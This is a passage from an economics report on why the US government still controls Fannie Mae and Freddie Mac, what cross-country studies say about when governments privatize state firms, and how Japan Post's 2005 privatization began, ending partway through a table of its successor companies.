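The firms drew about $191 billion in all, so they owed the Treasury a dividend of about $19.1 billion a year. Suppose they had no net worth left and earned $10 billion in a year. They would be $9.1 billion short of the dividend, and the Treasury would have to cover the shortfall, in effect paying part of its own dividend. Its claim would then rise to $200.1 billion, and the next year's dividend to $20 billion.

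In August 2012 the Treasury and FHFA replaced the 10% dividend with one that took nearly all the firms' profits. Each firm had to hand over any net worth above a small reserve, which started at $3 billion and was due to shrink to zero. This ended the circular borrowing, but it also kept the firms from rebuilding their capital, however much they earned. The Obama administration expected to wind the firms down, so it saw no need for them to rebuild capital.

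The new dividend brought in far more than the firms had drawn. Freddie Mac (2026) reports drawing $71.6 billion and paying $119.7 billion in dividends. *Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac* (Bradford, 2026), a shareholder's account, puts the two firms' combined dividends at about $301 billion. These payments did not reduce the Treasury's claim, because they counted as dividends and not as repayment.

Since 2019 the firms have kept their earnings, but the Treasury's claim has grown by the same amount. If Freddie Mac's net worth grows by $3.8 billion in one quarter, the claim grows by $3.8 billion in the next. This is why Fannie Mae reports earnings of zero per share every quarter, according to an analyst quoted in National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae g-fee gains outweighed by loss provisions, valuations*.

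The figures for early 2026 show how far the firms are from being able to leave government control. The net worth and the claims come from the firms' accounts, including Fannie Mae's *Form 10-Q* (2026), and the capital figures come from *Fannie and Freddie Are Staying Put* (Kaufman, 2026).

| $ billion | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net worth at the start of 2026 | 109.0 | 70.4 | 179.4 |
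| Treasury's claim at the end of March | 230.5 | 143.0 | 373.5 |
| Capital the firm still needs | 187 | 141 | 328 |

By the end of September the claim was due to reach $388 billion. The last row is a shortfall, so the firms would need this much on top of what already counts as capital. It is larger than one might expect from firms worth $179 billion, because regulators don't count the Treasury's preferred stock as capital. At the end of June, Fannie Mae had a net worth of $116.5 billion. Subtracting $120.8 billion for the Treasury's stock and $9.2 billion for tax assets and other adjustments leaves

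116.5 − 120.8 − 9.2 = −$13.5 billion

On the broadest measure, Fannie Mae needs $194 billion of capital, so it is about $208 billion short. (Its $187 billion in the table matches a narrower measure from the end of 2025.)

Fannie Mae's net worth is growing by about $15 billion a year, so closing this gap out of profits would take about fourteen years. By then the Treasury's claim on the firm would exceed $440 billion. Fannie Mae would then resume paying dividends to the Treasury, at 10% of the claim or the whole increase in net worth, whichever was less. Ten per cent of $440 billion is $44 billion, about three times what Fannie Mae now earns, so the Treasury would again take all the profit and no investor would buy new shares.

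### What the Treasury would get for leaving

The Treasury could solve this problem by giving up some of its claim or by exchanging it for common stock, as it did at AIG in 2011. It would not need a new law, since it and FHFA changed the terms on their own in 2012, 2019 and 2021.

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, has compared two ways to end government control. In the first, the Treasury would exchange its preferred stock for common stock, the firms would sell new shares to raise capital, and the Treasury would sell its shares over time. The Treasury would receive about $170 billion. In the second, FHFA would put the firms into receivership, a process much like bankruptcy, and move their business to new companies. Those companies would sell shares, and the old firms' creditors and shareholders would be paid in order of rank. The Treasury would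 receive about $206 billion, and the other shareholders would almost certainly receive nothing.

Either sum is only about half of the Treasury's claim of nearly $400 billion. The government has already received more in dividends than it put into the companies, but an official who accepted $170 billion for the claim would still have to defend the decision. The Real Estate Roundtable, an industry group, says ending government control would require a massive refinancing, a gift of tens of billions of dollars from taxpayers, or both. British ministers faced a similar problem when they sold RBS shares for less than the government had paid.

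These estimates depend heavily on future profits and on what investors will pay for them. In December 2024, CBO updated a 2020 analysis and found that the firms might now attract investors more easily because their finances had improved, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CBO report* (2024).

A sale would also take years. Layton estimated in 2023 that the firms would need three to five years to leave conservatorship, and that the Treasury would then own most of their shares and need several more years to sell them. Until it had sold enough of them, state control would have ended by the legal test, but not by the asset test and probably not by the practical one.

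### How people came to prefer control

The Obama administration thought Congress should decide what would replace the two firms, since Congress had created them. Between about 2010 and 2016, academics, trade groups and members of Congress proposed many replacements, including a lenders' cooperative, a single state corporation and a market with almost no government role. The bill that got furthest, which would have created many smaller competitors, passed the Senate Banking Committee in 2014 but went no further. Layton helped analyse the leading proposals and concluded that none of them would have worked, though he was then running one of the firms they would have replaced.

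In the meantime, FHFA corrected many of the faults that had made people want to replace the firms. It cut their investment portfolios to less than a fifth of their former size, had them pass some of their mortgage risk to investors, and banned them from lobbying. According to Layton, lenders believe the firms work better than they ever did before 2008. Between 2017 and 2019, the lenders' leaders stopped asking for replacements and began arguing for keeping the two firms and their reforms. This is close to what Fernandez and Rodrik's model predicts. The lenders had not been asked to vote for conservatorship, but their experience with it showed them what they could lose.

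The lobbying ban also weakened those who would normally press for an end to government control. GM's managers paid extra to get the government out, but Fannie Mae's directors owe their duties only to FHFA, whose director has chaired the board since March 2025. The old shareholders still want the firms released, but they have no say in running them.

Control lets a president change housing policy without asking Congress. In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the Treasury and FHFA limited the firms' purchases of mortgages on second homes and rental properties. The Biden administration suspended some of these limits that September and removed the suspended ones in January 2025. Congress did not vote on any of these changes. Layton suggests that this freedom may be why the Biden administration took no steps towards ending government control.

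The government also collects money from the firms. Since April 2012, the firms have charged an extra tenth of a percentage point on the mortgages they guarantee and passed the money to the Treasury. The charge is about $300 a year on a $300,000 mortgage. Congress introduced it to pay for a temporary payroll tax cut and later extended it until 2032 in an infrastructure law. It brought in $6.4 billion in fiscal year 2025.

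The budget's treatment of the dividends made control look cheaper than it was. CBO's *The Budgetary Impact of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2010) noted that the administration counted the dividends as receipts but did not show the full cost of the risk the government was taking. An administration that gave up the dividends would have had to replace that money. This may help explain why control lasted after 2012, but the explanation is weaker now because the Treasury has received no cash dividends in recent years. Congress could also keep the mortgage charge even if the firms were private.

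### Why investors' expectations make an exit risky

The written guarantee has reassured investors, who now see no more risk of default in the firms' securities than in other US government securities, according to the New York Fed. If they doubted the guarantee, they would have to study the firms' finances as they would any other borrower's. Trading would become more expensive, and home buyers would pay part of the cost through higher mortgage rates. An increase of a quarter of a percentage point would cost someone with a $300,000 mortgage about $750 in the first year, and voters would know which officials were responsible.

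Investors have also adapted to the common security that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac developed under conservatorship. The firms used to issue separate securities, which traded at different prices. The common one has made trading easier and lowered borrowing costs, but it works only as long as investors consider the two firms equally safe. If they stopped doing so after a release, the market might have to split again, and there are no guidelines for splitting it. This is lock-in in the strict sense, because conservatorship helped create an arrangement that now makes ending conservatorship more expensive.

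How much mortgage rates would rise is uncertain. An older CBO analysis, which Real Estate Daily News reprinted, concluded that they would probably not rise significantly if the change was gradual, because the firms' fees were already close to what private insurers would charge. But a gradual change requires several administrations to follow the same plan.

A government would also struggle to persuade investors that it would let the firms fail next time. Before 2008, CBO left the unwritten guarantee out of its estimates. It now says that the events of that year would support counting the cost even if the government released the firms without an explicit promise to back them, according to CREFC's *CBO Report Examines GSE Conservatorship Exit Costs* (2025). Releasing the firms might therefore return the profits to private owners and leave taxpayers with much of the risk.

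### Why the courts did not force an exit

Shareholders began suing over the rescue terms in 2013. The law that created FHFA bars courts from restraining the agency when it acts within its powers as a conservator. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that this provision blocked the shareholders' claim against the 2012 dividend, because a conservator could act in the public's interest even when that was not best for the firms.

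On another point, the court agreed with the shareholders that the president must be free to dismiss FHFA's director, but this did not help them. The same day, President Biden replaced the director, Mark Calabria, who had been preparing the firms for release.

Shareholders did better with a jury, which in August 2023 awarded Fannie Mae's preferred shareholders $299.4 million over the 2012 change. The court added $199.7 million in interest, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in July 2026. But Fannie Mae has to pay, not the Treasury, and the total is about eleven days of the firm's profits. In March 2026 a judge in Michigan dismissed one of the last other suits, and the shareholders have appealed. Even a much larger award would only compensate shareholders for their losses and would not oblige FHFA to give up control.

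### The share sale that didn't happen

In 2025 the Trump administration said it wanted to sell shares in both firms. Officials spoke of raising $30 billion before the end of the year, according to the consultancy Capstone. Investors seem to have taken the plan seriously. The value of the Treasury's warrants, which depends on the price of the common stock, rose from about $8 billion to $79 billion in the year to September 2025. But even if the firms had received the whole $30 billion, it would have covered less than a tenth of the capital they needed.

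The sale did not take place. In June 2026 FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, also became the government's intelligence chief, and analysts expected further delay (Martinez, 2026, *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*). On 20 October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he imagined that the administration would turn to the ownership question "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). By mid-November the trade press was explaining why the plan had failed. Kaufman pointed to the capital shortfall, while Pascus (2026), in *How the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Privatization Fell Apart*, attributed the failure partly to Trump and Pulte.

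The next deadline is September 2028, when the Treasury's warrants expire. Investors are watching it, including Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 crisis, according to *Influential investor updates Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac outlook* (Sinnock, 2026). If the Treasury lets the warrants lapse, it will lose a right worth tens of billions of dollars. But the deadline applies only to the government's right to buy shares, unlike the 1946 deadline that ended price control. The Treasury's preferred stock, its promise of support and FHFA's control would all continue. The Treasury could also exercise the warrants and become the majority shareholder without releasing the firms.

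### Why the bank and car stakes were different

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac sell a guarantee that investors value because the government stands behind it. Before selling the firms, the government has to decide whether to keep backing them and what to charge for doing so. GM, by contrast, could sell cars, and Citigroup could take deposits, without the special support they had received in the crisis. This difference matters more than the size of the Treasury's claim, which cannot be the main reason control lasted, since the government also held a very large claim on AIG and exchanged it for shares it could sell.

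The government also set different conditions for leaving the mortgage firms than for leaving the banks and carmakers. It had promised to sell its bank and car shares as soon as practicable, which the Treasury could do on its own. In its accounts, the Treasury describes the aim of the mortgage rescue as keeping the firms solvent while the administration and Congress decide how to change the system. Congress has never decided, and the existing arrangement continues if it doesn't. In the 2025 accounts, the Treasury still says it does not expect the government's relationship with the firms to be permanent.

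The delay in ending government control visibly hurts few people. GM's customers disliked buying from "Government Motors", but most home buyers don't know or care who controls the company that guarantees their mortgage.

### Has control worked?

Layton argues that the firms have strengthened the housing market more under conservatorship than they did before it. They have better technology and customer service, manage risk more carefully and no longer use cheap money to run huge portfolios. Neither firm needed money from the Treasury in the 2024 or 2025 fiscal year. Layton once ran one of the firms, so he is partly judging his own work, but the lenders, who had wanted to replace the firms, have changed their minds, which supports his argument.

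The shareholders reply that the government has been paid back with a profit of $110 billion but has kept its claim. They bought shares in private companies, and the 2012 change took nearly all the profits just as the firms were recovering. The Treasury's defenders can answer that the shares would probably have been worthless without the rescue, and that the government still has to provide up to $254 billion if the firms get into trouble. That answer justifies charging the firms for support, but not a claim that rises with every dollar they earn. *A Matter of Facts* (Howard, 2025), which takes the shareholders' side, notes that investors valued the firms at only about three times their yearly earnings, largely because nobody knew how the government would settle its claim.

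Other critics worry more about the government's power than about the shareholders' losses. McAlinden (2026), in *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*, reports that the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman wants the conservatorships to end by the end of 2027 and warns that a future Democratic administration could use the firms as a weapon. Ackman is a shareholder and would gain from a release. Michel (2026), in *Never Truly Private*, objects that the firms have a larger share of the mortgage market after eighteen years of federal control than when they failed. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants private lenders to carry more of the risk, because the longer the firms dominate the market, the fewer competitors will be ready to replace them.

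The Treasury's guarantee probably still serves a purpose, and a government starting from scratch today might well create one. It would be much less likely to put two solvent, profitable companies into conservatorship. The Treasury could keep guaranteeing the firms for a fixed fee, and FHFA could regulate them like any other large financial company, while private owners chose the managers. That would preserve most of what lenders and investors value, so the guarantee's usefulness is not a good reason for the government to keep running the firms.

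## Do budget strain, poor performance and foreign competition make governments sell?

The US government still controls Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but many governments have sold much of what they once owned. *The International Monetary Fund and the Global Spread of Privatization* (Brune, Garrett and Kogut, 2004) counts more than 8,000 sales between 1985 and 1999, worth over $1.1 trillion. Many of these sales left the government in control. Budget strain helps explain when governments sell, but poor performance and foreign competition explain less than one might expect.

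### What a politician loses by selling

*A Theory of Privatization* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1996) assumes, as Shleifer and Vishny's 1994 model did, that politicians want state firms to employ more people than the firms need. The extra jobs reduce the firm's profit, but few voters know by how much. A private owner would want a subsidy to keep the same workers, and a subsidy is much harder to hide.

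Suppose a state firm spends $20 million a year on 500 workers it doesn't need. The minister in charge values the resulting votes and goodwill at 60 cents per dollar spent, or $12 million. The lost profit is hard to see, so the minister loses support worth only 20 cents per dollar, or $4 million. The net political gain is worth $8 million to the minister, who therefore keeps the workers.

If the government sells the firm, the new owner will keep the 500 workers only if the government pays a subsidy of at least $20 million a year. Newspapers and the opposition can find that subsidy in the budget, so the minister loses 80 cents' worth of support for each dollar paid. The minister would lose $16 million of support and gain only $12 million by saving the jobs, so the government pays no subsidy and the owner cuts them.

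The sale changes the firm only because subsidies are embarrassing. If a dollar of subsidy cost the minister 50 cents instead of 80, the minister would pay up to $24 million to save the jobs, and the owner would accept anything over $20 million. Ivanovic, Uberti and Imami (2023), in *Opportunistic privatization*, use a version of the model in which the two sides settle on a subsidy of

S = ½ (q/k + 1) γ

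where γ is the cost of the extra workers, q is what the minister gains from each dollar spent on them, and k is what each dollar of subsidy costs the minister. With γ at $20 million, q at 0.6 and k at 0.5, the subsidy is $22 million. The firm is now private, but it still employs the 500 workers, and the public pays $22 million a year where it used to lose $20 million in profit.

The model is better at explaining why a sale changes a firm than why a politician would agree to one. In the first version of the example, the minister loses $8 million worth of support by selling. Usually someone else in government has to want the sale, such as a finance minister who is blamed for deficits and gets no credit for the jobs. Budget strain can also change the first minister's mind. If the treasury starts asking where the firm's profit went, and the minister now loses 70 cents' worth of support for each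 lost dollar, keeping the workers loses $14 million worth of support, more than it gains. The minister then has little to lose from a sale.

### Soft budgets

The Hungarian economist János Kornai argued that managers in socialist economies paid little attention to costs because their firms had a soft budget constraint, meaning that the firms could justifiably expect the state to cover their losses.

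Even a government that cares only about money can find it hard to refuse a rescue. Suppose a state bank has lent a factory $100 million for a project that is going badly. The bank can close the project and recover $20 million, or lend another $50 million and get $75 million back. Lending more leaves it with $25 million instead of $20 million, so it lends, although the project will have cost $150 million and returned $75 million. A manager who expects the second loan has little reason to turn down a bad project.

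Soft budgets give a treasury a reason to sell, because it has to keep covering firms' losses, but they also give workers, managers and lenders a reason to resist. Bortolotti, Fantini and Siniscalco (2001), in *Privatisation Around the World*, found that sales were less likely in a group of countries with powerful banks, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, after allowing for wealth, debt and the size of the stock market. They suggest that the banks liked lending to state firms that the government would not let fail, but the paper has no direct evidence of banks blocking a sale.

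Selling a state firm does not by itself end its bailouts, since governments also rescue private companies, as the United States did with GM. Boycko and his co-authors argue that privatization works better when monetary policy is tight and when the new owners are outside investors rather than the firm's managers or employees. Cheap credit from a central bank is a subsidy that few voters notice, so a government that gives it up has to subsidise firms more openly.

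### The cross-country studies

Several studies compare countries to find out which governments sell. Bortolotti and his co-authors estimate whether a government sold anything in a given year, and then how much it sold. Brune and colleagues focus on borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that are struggling to pay their foreign bills. Bortolotti and Pinotti look at political systems in *The Political Economy of Privatization* (2003), while Obinger, Schmitt and Zohlnhöfer (2013) look at the party in power.

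| Study | Sample | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Bortolotti and colleagues | 34 countries, 1977–99, none of them post-communist | The chance of a sale each year, then the revenue and the share of capital sold |
| Brune and colleagues | 96 countries, 1985–99 | Total sales against conditions in 1980–84, then sales year by year |
| Bortolotti and Pinotti | 21 industrial countries, 1977–99 | The chance and extent of sales under different political systems |
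| Obinger and colleagues | 20 countries, 1980–2007 | Privatization under different parties, allowing for globalization and European integration |

### Public debt

In Bortolotti and colleagues' sample of 34 countries, governments made at least one sale in 251 of 589 country-years. Public debt averaged 57% of GDP in years with a sale and 45% in years without one. Higher debt still made a sale more likely after controlling for wealth, growth, stock markets and the party in power. The estimates imply that an increase in debt of ten percentage points of GDP would raise a 50% chance of a sale to about 52% in the whole sample, and to just over 70% among OECD members. Because these estimates differ so much, neither is a good guide to the effect of debt in a particular country.

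Debt did not reliably predict how much a government raised from sales, although the final article, *Privatisation around the world* (2004), describes the typical sellers as wealthy democracies with high public debt and deep stock markets. Brune and colleagues found that an extra percentage point of GDP on the deficit in the early 1980s was associated with additional sales worth about 0.3% of GDP over the next fifteen years, but they found no clear link between one year's deficit and the next year's sales.

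Borrowing from the IMF had a larger effect. For every dollar a country owed the IMF in the early 1980s, it sold assets worth about 50 cents over the following fifteen years. In the year-by-year figures, the effect appears only in the 1990s, when the IMF was pressing harder for privatization. Debts to the World Bank, which enforced its conditions less strictly, had no clear effect.

IMF debt raised revenue from sales much more than it raised the number of sales. Brune and colleagues therefore favor the explanation that investors paid more because they trusted a government under IMF supervision to keep its promises, over the more obvious one that the IMF made its borrowers sell. But IMF borrowers may also have sold larger firms, and the study cannot easily separate price from quantity. Its comparison of Ghana and Nigeria has this problem. In the 1990s Ghana owed the IMF an average of 9% of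 its GDP and sold assets worth 22% of its 1985 GDP, while Nigeria owed the IMF nothing and sold 4%, but most of Ghana's revenue came from a single gold-mining company, Ashanti Goldfields.

A sale does not necessarily improve a government's finances, even if it raises a lot of cash. Mackenzie (1998) argues in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Privatization* that governments should generally count the proceeds as financing, much like borrowed money, rather than as revenue. Suppose a firm pays the treasury $50 million a year and the government sells it for $500 million. If the government uses the money to repay debt at 5% interest, it saves $25 million a year in interest but gives up $50 million in income. Part of that difference compensates the government for the risk of owning a company, but a treasury that needs steady income may well prefer to keep the firm.

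The calculation changes if the firm is badly run. Suppose it pays the treasury only $10 million a year because it employs too many people, but a buyer who plans to cut the jobs will still pay $500 million. By selling, the government saves $25 million a year in interest and gives up only $10 million. So a government under budget strain that plans ahead should sell its badly run firms and keep its well-run ones. If it needs cash within months, it will sell whichever firms buyers want most.

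### Poor performance

Dinc and Gupta (2011), in *The Decision to Privatize*, found that the Indian government was likely to sell profitable firms, and firms with lower wage bills, early. This makes more sense if the government wanted to raise money with little opposition than if it wanted to fix the firms that most needed fixing, because buyers want profitable firms and a firm with a small payroll has fewer workers to protest. Indian governments have mostly sold shares gradually, to meet immediate budget needs, and they call the policy "disinvestment". The British government's long wait to sell RBS fits the same pattern.

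Whether private owners run firms better is a separate question. In a 2001 review of the research, the economists William Megginson and Jeffry Netter concluded that privatization had, on balance, been good for firms and economies. In their survey of this research, Ivanovic and colleagues reported that the results were best in rich countries and the more developed post-communist ones, and mixed or even negative where institutions were weak.

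Simple comparisons of a firm before and after its sale can mislead, because governments often improve a firm to prepare it for sale. Dewenter and Malatesta, whose work Brune and colleagues discuss, found that firms did better in the three years before a sale but no better than other firms afterwards. This could be evidence against privatization, or evidence that the prospect of a sale makes a government stop interfering. In Turkey, firms began to shed workers once the government listed them for sale. After privatization they cut their workforce further, by about 65% in the long run, and their profit margins rose by 18%, but their real sales ended up no higher. Much of the owners' gain may therefore have come at the workers' expense.

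Dinc and Gupta tried to avoid the problem by using political competition, which affected when the Indian government sold a firm but should not directly affect how well the firm was run. They found that privatization improved performance. The method fails if politicians treated firms in contested regions differently in other ways, for instance by giving them more orders. *The public sector and the misallocation of labor* studies the whole Indian economy between 1991 and 2005 and finds that workers moved out of the public sector after privatizations, which appears to have raised productivity substantially. Economy-wide evidence matters because a firm can become more profitable by dismissing people who then find no other work.

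How much control the government gives up also seems to affect how firms perform after privatization. Among 53 Italian companies privatized between 1992 and 2005, the full transfer of control to private investors was the most important factor in whether performance improved. Boycko and his co-authors would expect this, because a minister who can still appoint the managers can still have them hire too many people.

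Even if the gains were large, they cannot easily explain the first wave of sales. Brune and colleagues point out that most of the favourable evidence appeared after governments had decided to sell in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Those governments may have believed that private owners would do better, but they had little systematic research to support that belief.

### Parties and elections

Right-wing governments were in office in 40% of the country-years with a sale and 27% of those without one. Bortolotti and colleagues' estimates, which allow for debt and other factors, imply that a right-wing government would increase a 50% chance of a sale to about 61%, or to around 70% in the OECD. Right-wing governments in the OECD also raised about 0.4% of GDP more in years when they sold something. In the whole sample, the effect on the chance of a sale is only marginally significant, and there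 is no clear effect on revenue. Obinger and his co-authors, using data on public ownership instead of sale proceeds, also found that parties continued to influence privatization in rich democracies.

One reason for a right-wing government to sell state firms is that people who own shares may vote for it. In a model by Biais and Perotti, which Bortolotti and colleagues set out to test, the government sells shares cheaply to middle-class voters, who then have something to lose if the left wins and redistributes wealth.

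Left-wing governments sold a good deal too. In France, the left won the June 1997 election and then raised 93% of that year's privatization revenue. Among EU and OECD countries in the 1990s, parties differed only where economic problems were moderate, and left and right behaved much alike when budgets were in serious trouble.

Political systems affect how easily a government can carry out a sale it wants. Bortolotti and Pinotti found more privatization under majoritarian systems, which tend to give one party control of the government. They also found that sales come later where several parties share power, and they attribute the delay to a "war of attrition" in which each party holds out for the others to bear the burden.

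Studies conflict on how elections affect sales. The Indian government delayed sales in regions where the governing party faced stronger competition, and it sold no firm in the home state of the minister in charge of privatization. In the 34-country sample, the stakes that governments sold were about five or six percentage points smaller in election years. But Ivanovic and colleagues, who studied nearly all the firms that Serbia's government sold between 2001 and 2019, found that sales rose in the three months before presidential elections. A leader can also make a sale an election issue, as Japan's prime minister did with the post office in 2005.

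The earlier example of the minister suggests how the findings from India and Serbia can both be right. Suppose an election campaign draws attention to waste in state firms, so that the minister loses 58 cents' worth of support for each dollar of lost profit. Keeping the 500 workers in a state firm is now worth only $0.4 million to the minister. If the minister loses 50 cents' worth of support for each dollar of subsidy, selling the firm and paying the new owner to keep the workers is worth $1 million. A minister who can make such a deal sells before the election, while one who expects the buyer to dismiss the workers waits until after it.

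Serbian firms that the government sold just before elections went for less than similar firms, had higher costs afterwards and were more likely to go bankrupt. Ivanovic and colleagues interpret the low prices as a hidden subsidy to buyers who kept costs high for political reasons. Haste might also explain some of these results, since a government in a rush may accept a low price from a bad buyer.

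### Foreign competition, European rules and imitation

In theory, foreign competition should encourage governments to sell firms by making waste harder to hide. A state telephone monopoly with too many workers can charge its customers more, but a state airline that raises fares for the same reason loses passengers to foreign rivals and then has to ask the treasury for money.

The cross-country evidence that foreign competition makes governments sell is weak. Brune and colleagues found that neither trade nor foreign investment, measured as a share of GDP, had any clear effect on sales. Globalization also poorly explained the state's retreat from infrastructure in 20 countries between 1970 and 2000. But trade as a share of GDP is a crude measure of the pressure on state firms, because a country can export half of what it makes while its state firms sell electricity and train tickets at home.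 A better test would compare industries within a country to see whether the government first sold the firms that faced foreign rivals.

European Union rules put more direct pressure on governments. The EU treaties let each country decide who owns its companies, but the European Commission can prohibit state aid that distorts competition. If a government puts money into its own firm on terms that a private investor would refuse, the Commission treats the money as aid and can demand changes in return for approving it. The firm can then rely less on state money, and it becomes less useful to politicians. The single market also opened protected industries such as telecommunications to competition, so governments could no longer earn monopoly profits from the telephone companies they still owned.

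Under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, countries that wanted to join the single currency were supposed to bring their public debt down towards 60% of GDP. Italy's debt was about 105% of GDP that year. Over the next eight years its government raised $101 billion from privatization and put the money into funds for repaying debt. The proceeds were less than a tenth of GDP, so they could not have brought Italy's debt close to 60%. The sales may have been more useful as a signal to other governments and investors that Italy was serious about the target.

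Governments also copied each other. Chile and Britain sold state firms early, other rich countries followed, and then the practice spread to most of the developing world. The number of countries selling rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, as it does when people adopt a new technology. That pattern alone does not prove imitation, since many countries had debt problems in the 1980s and the IMF was giving them similar advice. But in the 20 countries mentioned above, the spread of ideas and policy models explained more of the state's retreat from infrastructure than globalization did.

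### What the studies cannot separate

The most consistent predictor of a sale is a stock market that can absorb the shares. In years when governments in the 34-country sample sold something, the stock market averaged 50% of GDP, compared with 27% in other years. Brune and colleagues found that a working stock market added about a quarter of a percent of GDP to a country's annual sales. The stock market affects governments' opportunity to sell more than their motive, which helps explain why sales slowed when share prices fell between 2000 and 2002.

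The effects of debt and ideology on sales are hard to separate because the two often change together. A debt crisis can bring a right-wing party to power, and the party may then sell firms because of the debt, its beliefs, or a promise to the IMF. Separating these reasons requires enough left-wing governments with high debt and right-wing ones with low debt, and a few dozen countries may not include enough of them. Sales also reduce debt and enlarge stock markets, so it can be hard to tell cause from effect. Bortolotti and colleagues use the previous year's figures, which only partly solves this problem.

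A more serious problem is that sale revenue does not measure how much control a government gave up. Japan raised about $55 billion in the 1980s from two offerings of shares in its telephone company, NTT, each of only about 12% of the company. In a regression on revenue, these sales count as one of the largest privatizations in history, but the government remained by far the biggest owner. The same was true of most large sales. Governments sold a majority of the stock in only 30% of 617 companies whose shares they sold to the public between 1977 and 1999.

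The factors that start a programme of sales can also slow it down. Between 1982 and 1999, countries that began selling firms early tended to sell them more slowly. A large state sector gives a government more to sell, but it also gives more people a reason to defend what is left. Obinger, Traub and colleagues (2010), in *Der Rückzug des Staates aus unternehmerischen Tätigkeiten*, reviewed the research on rich countries since 1980 and found considerable gaps in what it could explain. Budget strain is the best supported of the three reasons for selling, but the evidence that it leads governments to sell shares is much stronger than the evidence that it leads them to give up control.

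### State ownership since 2008

State firms have become more prominent since the privatization wave. The OECD counted 126 of them among the world's 500 largest companies in 2023, up from 34 in 2000. In 2020 the IMF estimated that state firms' assets were worth about half of the world's yearly output.

Most of the increase in the OECD's count came from China, where existing state companies grew along with the economy, and not from governments taking back what they had sold. Some governments elsewhere have bought firms. France, which already owned most of the electricity company EDF, bought out the other shareholders in 2023. The World Bank's privatization database ended in 2008, so researchers cannot rerun the older tests on newer figures from the same source.

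Public debt no longer seems to lead to sales as it once did. Governments in rich countries owe far more, relative to GDP, than they did in the 1990s, but few have started large new privatization programmes. This may be partly because they had already sold the firms that were easiest to sell. Low interest rates may also have discouraged sales in the 2010s. If a government pays 1% interest on its debt, selling a firm for $500 million saves it $5 million a year, so it would lose money by selling a firm that pays it $10 million a year, even a badly run one. But low rates also raise the price buyers will pay, and sales have not returned to their 1990s level even though rates have risen since 2021.

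Foreign competition now often leads governments to buy stakes in firms. In the 1990s, a government with a struggling state airline or steelmaker could conclude that it was a bad owner and should sell. The United States has recently taken stakes in makers of chips and rare-earth magnets, partly because it fears depending on Chinese suppliers, many of which the Chinese government supports. A Republican administration took these stakes, so the link between right-wing parties and private ownership may be weakening, although one administration is not much evidence.

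European state-aid rules still push governments to sell. During the pandemic in 2020, Germany took a 20% stake in the airline Lufthansa on terms that required it to sell within a few years, and it had sold all its shares by September 2022. That December it nationalised Uniper, a gas importer that had lost its Russian supplies. The European Commission approved the rescue on condition that Germany reduce its holding to no more than 25% plus one share by the end of 2028. No outside authority can set the US government such a deadline.

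## How was Japan Post privatized, and why was the plan partly reversed?

In 2005 Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed laws requiring the government to split up the national post office and to sell all of its bank and life insurer by September 2017. But the post office's holding company still owns almost half of the bank, and a law of June 2026 requires it to keep more than a third.

### What was at stake

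Japan Post delivered the mail and was also one of the world's largest savings banks and insurers. It had $3 trillion of assets, according to Post & Parcel's *Japanese PM calls snap election*. The encyclopedia article *Japan Post* (2019) puts the insurance business at ¥126 trillion ($1.2 trillion) and all of Japan Post's holdings at a quarter of Japanese households' assets. Japan Post also held about a fifth of the national debt.

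For decades, the government lent postal savings to public bodies, which spent much of the money on construction. It ended the automatic transfer of savings in 2001, but Japan Post still put most of its money into government bonds. Japan Post had about 257,000 full-time employees in 2006, or over 400,000 workers including part-timers.

The postmasters were the best-organised constituency. Nakamoto (2001) reported in the Financial Times that there were 18,800 of them and that some worked very hard to protect their interests. Patricia Maclachlan, in *The People's Post Office* (2012), traces their position to the 1870s, when a government with little money recruited prominent local people to run post offices. She describes their postwar successors as public servants with private interests. Many owned their post office building and passed the job on to a relative. They knew most of the households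 in their district, and at elections they gathered votes for the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that had governed Japan most of the time since 1955.

### The election of 2005

Junichiro Koizumi, who became prime minister in 2001, had argued for postal privatization for years. The government told the Diet that privatization would make management more efficient and allow freer use of postal savings. Critics such as the historian Gavan McCormack replied that nobody had complained about the service (*What Koizumi's Post Office Reform Is All About*).

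The most important opponents of the sale belonged to Japan's governing right-wing party, the LDP, even though right-wing governments sell state firms somewhat more often than others do. The LDP's conservatives got votes from postal workers and money for public works from postal savings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan vote could see major shift*.

The LDP let Koizumi submit six bills in April 2005, although many of its members had doubts about them. He then made concessions to the doubters, including one that allowed the holding company to own shares in the bank and insurer after the 2017 deadline, according to *Privatization and Division*, part of Japan Post Holdings' official history. The lower house passed the bills in July by 233 votes to 228, with 37 LDP members voting against (Cogan, 2005, *Koizumi calls snap election after setback over Japan Post privatisation*).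 On 8 August the upper house rejected them by 125 to 108 because 22 LDP members voted with the opposition (Lawrence Journal-World, *Parliament rejects postal bill*).

A Japanese prime minister cannot dissolve the upper house, so Koizumi dissolved the lower house the same day and asked voters to decide whether to privatize the post office. He withdrew the party's backing from the 37 rebels and sent handpicked candidates to run against them, as Guardian Weekly's *Koizumi wins reform mandate* reported. LDP members had already risked losing the postmasters' votes if they supported privatization, and they now also risked losing the party's nomination if they opposed it.

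On 11 September the LDP won 296 of the 480 seats. With its coalition partner it had 327, more than the two thirds needed to override the upper house. The upper house could no longer block the bills, and in October it passed a set nearly identical to the first by 134 to 100. The lower house's committee had met 22 times to discuss the first set but only three times to discuss the second.

The election showed that a leader could defeat the postmasters, but it is weaker evidence that most Japanese wanted the sale. The LDP won 62% of the seats with 38% of the vote, as McCormack points out in *Koizumi's Coup*.

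### A sale spread over ten years

On 1 October 2007 five companies replaced Japan Post. The staff numbers come from Japan Post Holdings.

| Company | Staff in October 2007 | Planned owner after September 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding company | 3,500 | Government keeps just over a third |
| Mail delivery | 99,700 | Holding company |
| Post offices | 119,900 | Holding company |
| Bank | 11,600 | Private shareholders |
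| Life insurer | 5,400 | Private shareholders |

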